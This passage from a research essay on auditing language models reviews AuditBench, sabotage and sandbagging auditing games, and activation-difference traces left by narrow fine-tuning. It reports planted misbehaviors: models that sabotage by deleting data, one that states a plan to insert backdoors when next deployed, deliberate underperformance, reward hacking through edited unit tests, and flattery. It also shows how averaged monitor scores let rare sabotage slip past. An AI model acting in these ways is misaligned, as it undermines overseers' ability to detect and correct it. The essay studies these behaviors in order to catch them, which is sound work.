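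The scoring is generous, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The rates also depend heavily on which behaviors are tested. Without extra tools, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found deference to users, the behavior closest to the GPT-4o failure, in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Petri's longer conversations probably gave the deference more chances to appear.

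The agent had the same three kinds of prompting with and without the helper, so the difference in results came from how it used them. In two thirds of the runs where it could use raw text completion, it never tried it. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

The agent misread evidence from other tools. On the model that hard-codes test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* to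 describe how a tool can produce good evidence when tested alone and still fail to help the investigator. A more capable agent might narrow the gap.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. With the helper, raw text completion found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, and in 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

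### Audits that include innocent models

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested for both false alarms and missed saboteurs in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without that training. A researcher who performs Anthropic's real audits had two hours to classify all five, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor.

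He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. This was easier than searching for a hidden objective, because he knew he was looking for sabotage and nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal it.

The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had correctly flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results. If 1% of transcripts score 8 points higher on a 10-point scale, the average rises by only 0.08 points. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, a method that is also worth using to look for rare effects of a blended reward.

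Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging. They had to identify which two of five models deliberately underperformed, and on which tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that some of the planted models probably weren't different enough from innocent models that hadn't shown their full ability. A low score may therefore reflect poorly planted behavior as well as poor auditing.

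### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

The main objection to all these results is that planting a behavior leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

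$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[h_j^{\text{new}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x_n)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_n$ is a passage, *N* is the number of passages and $h_j$ is the activation at token *j* in the middle layer. This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, though it should have contained little information about it if fine-tuning had changed the model only on that subject. One model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it with its average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

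An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received these steered responses, along with the words that the difference most resembled. Without asking the models any questions, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 82% of the 33 models. With five questions, the rate rose to 91%. An agent with only chat access identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces look like overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can do better on it by always favoring that subject. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two.

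Broad chat training left minimal traces or none. Training on a blended reward also covers many subjects, so its effects may be just as hard to read this way. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded mostly on planted models that were narrow fine-tunes of the same kinds. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* provides similar evidence from the weights. It isolates AuditBench behaviors by keeping only the dominant direction of each weight change, which works because the changes are so concentrated.

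The objection applies less to AuditBench's success rates than it might seem, because none of its 13 tool configurations compares a fine-tuned model with the original. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may have made their models easier to audit in other ways.

### Making the test more realistic

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues added one web passage for every ten planted documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 2 means finding the general subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the added difficulty.

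A mixture that defeats one method may still leave traces that another can find. Diff Mining, which relies on next-token scores, found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted text. On the replicated reward-bias model, its top four tokens were all variants of "AI", which hints at the theme connecting the biases. With Spanish text, it found color words, which matched a bias specific to Spanish answers.

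Another option is to let the behavior arise more naturally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a planted model goes through roughly the same training as the real model of concern, their internal representations should roughly match too. By that standard, a model that learned to edit unit tests because doing so raised its reward is a better test case than one trained directly to please a chosen authority.

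Researchers can also study behaviors that nobody planted, such as OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Anthropic's agents found several unplanned behaviors in Claude 4, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. These findings show that the methods work beyond planted test cases, but researchers can't calculate a hit rate from them because nobody knows how many behaviors the auditors missed.

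Two independent audits of the same model could give a rough estimate of how many behaviors both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 behaviors, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 are also 40% of all behaviors, there are 20 in total. The two teams found 14 between them, so they missed 6. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that every behavior is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number missed is probably higher than 6.

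### What each kind of access contributes

Ordinary chat is often enough to reveal a behavior that appears in most responses, such as flattery, but it works badly for behaviors with a narrow trigger. One AuditBench model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the helper had the model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. That clue led the agent to the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

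More freedom in prompting gave the largest gains in AuditBench, 16 to 22 points, without any look inside the model. But most commercial interfaces offer little more than ordinary chat, so an outside auditor might need the developer's permission to use raw text or write in the user's place. Developers can also easily run this check on their own models. One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained, when given only the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The auditor hadn't tried this prompt during the game.

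Access to a model's weights does not always help an auditor. On the easiest group of AuditBench models, tools that inspect or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about 4 points. Gains on some single behaviors were much larger than the averages. Using chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Since the agent used many tools poorly, these results may understate what a skilled person could do with the weights.

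An earlier copy of the model may be more useful to an auditor than the final model's weights alone. The 91% success rate depended on having both models, though it comes from the kind of model that is easiest to compare. Developers have earlier checkpoints anyway, so keeping them only takes storage space.

The value of access to training data is harder to judge than that of any other kind of access. Anthropic found that searching the data and using interpretability tools were both key to its agent's success in the reward-bias game, but the data included documents that stated the biases outright. A blended reward comes with no such description of what it rewards. The closest equivalent is a set of rollouts with the score from each component, and an auditor would have to use uplift tests to work out what the reward favors.

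These games provide almost no evidence about how much such a log would help, because most of the models learned their planted objectives from documents, demonstrations or labeled responses and were never trained on a blended reward. A better test would plant the fault in the reward itself. The makers could add a hidden component that rewards flattery, run ordinary reinforcement learning on the full blend, and give the reward log to only half of the auditors.
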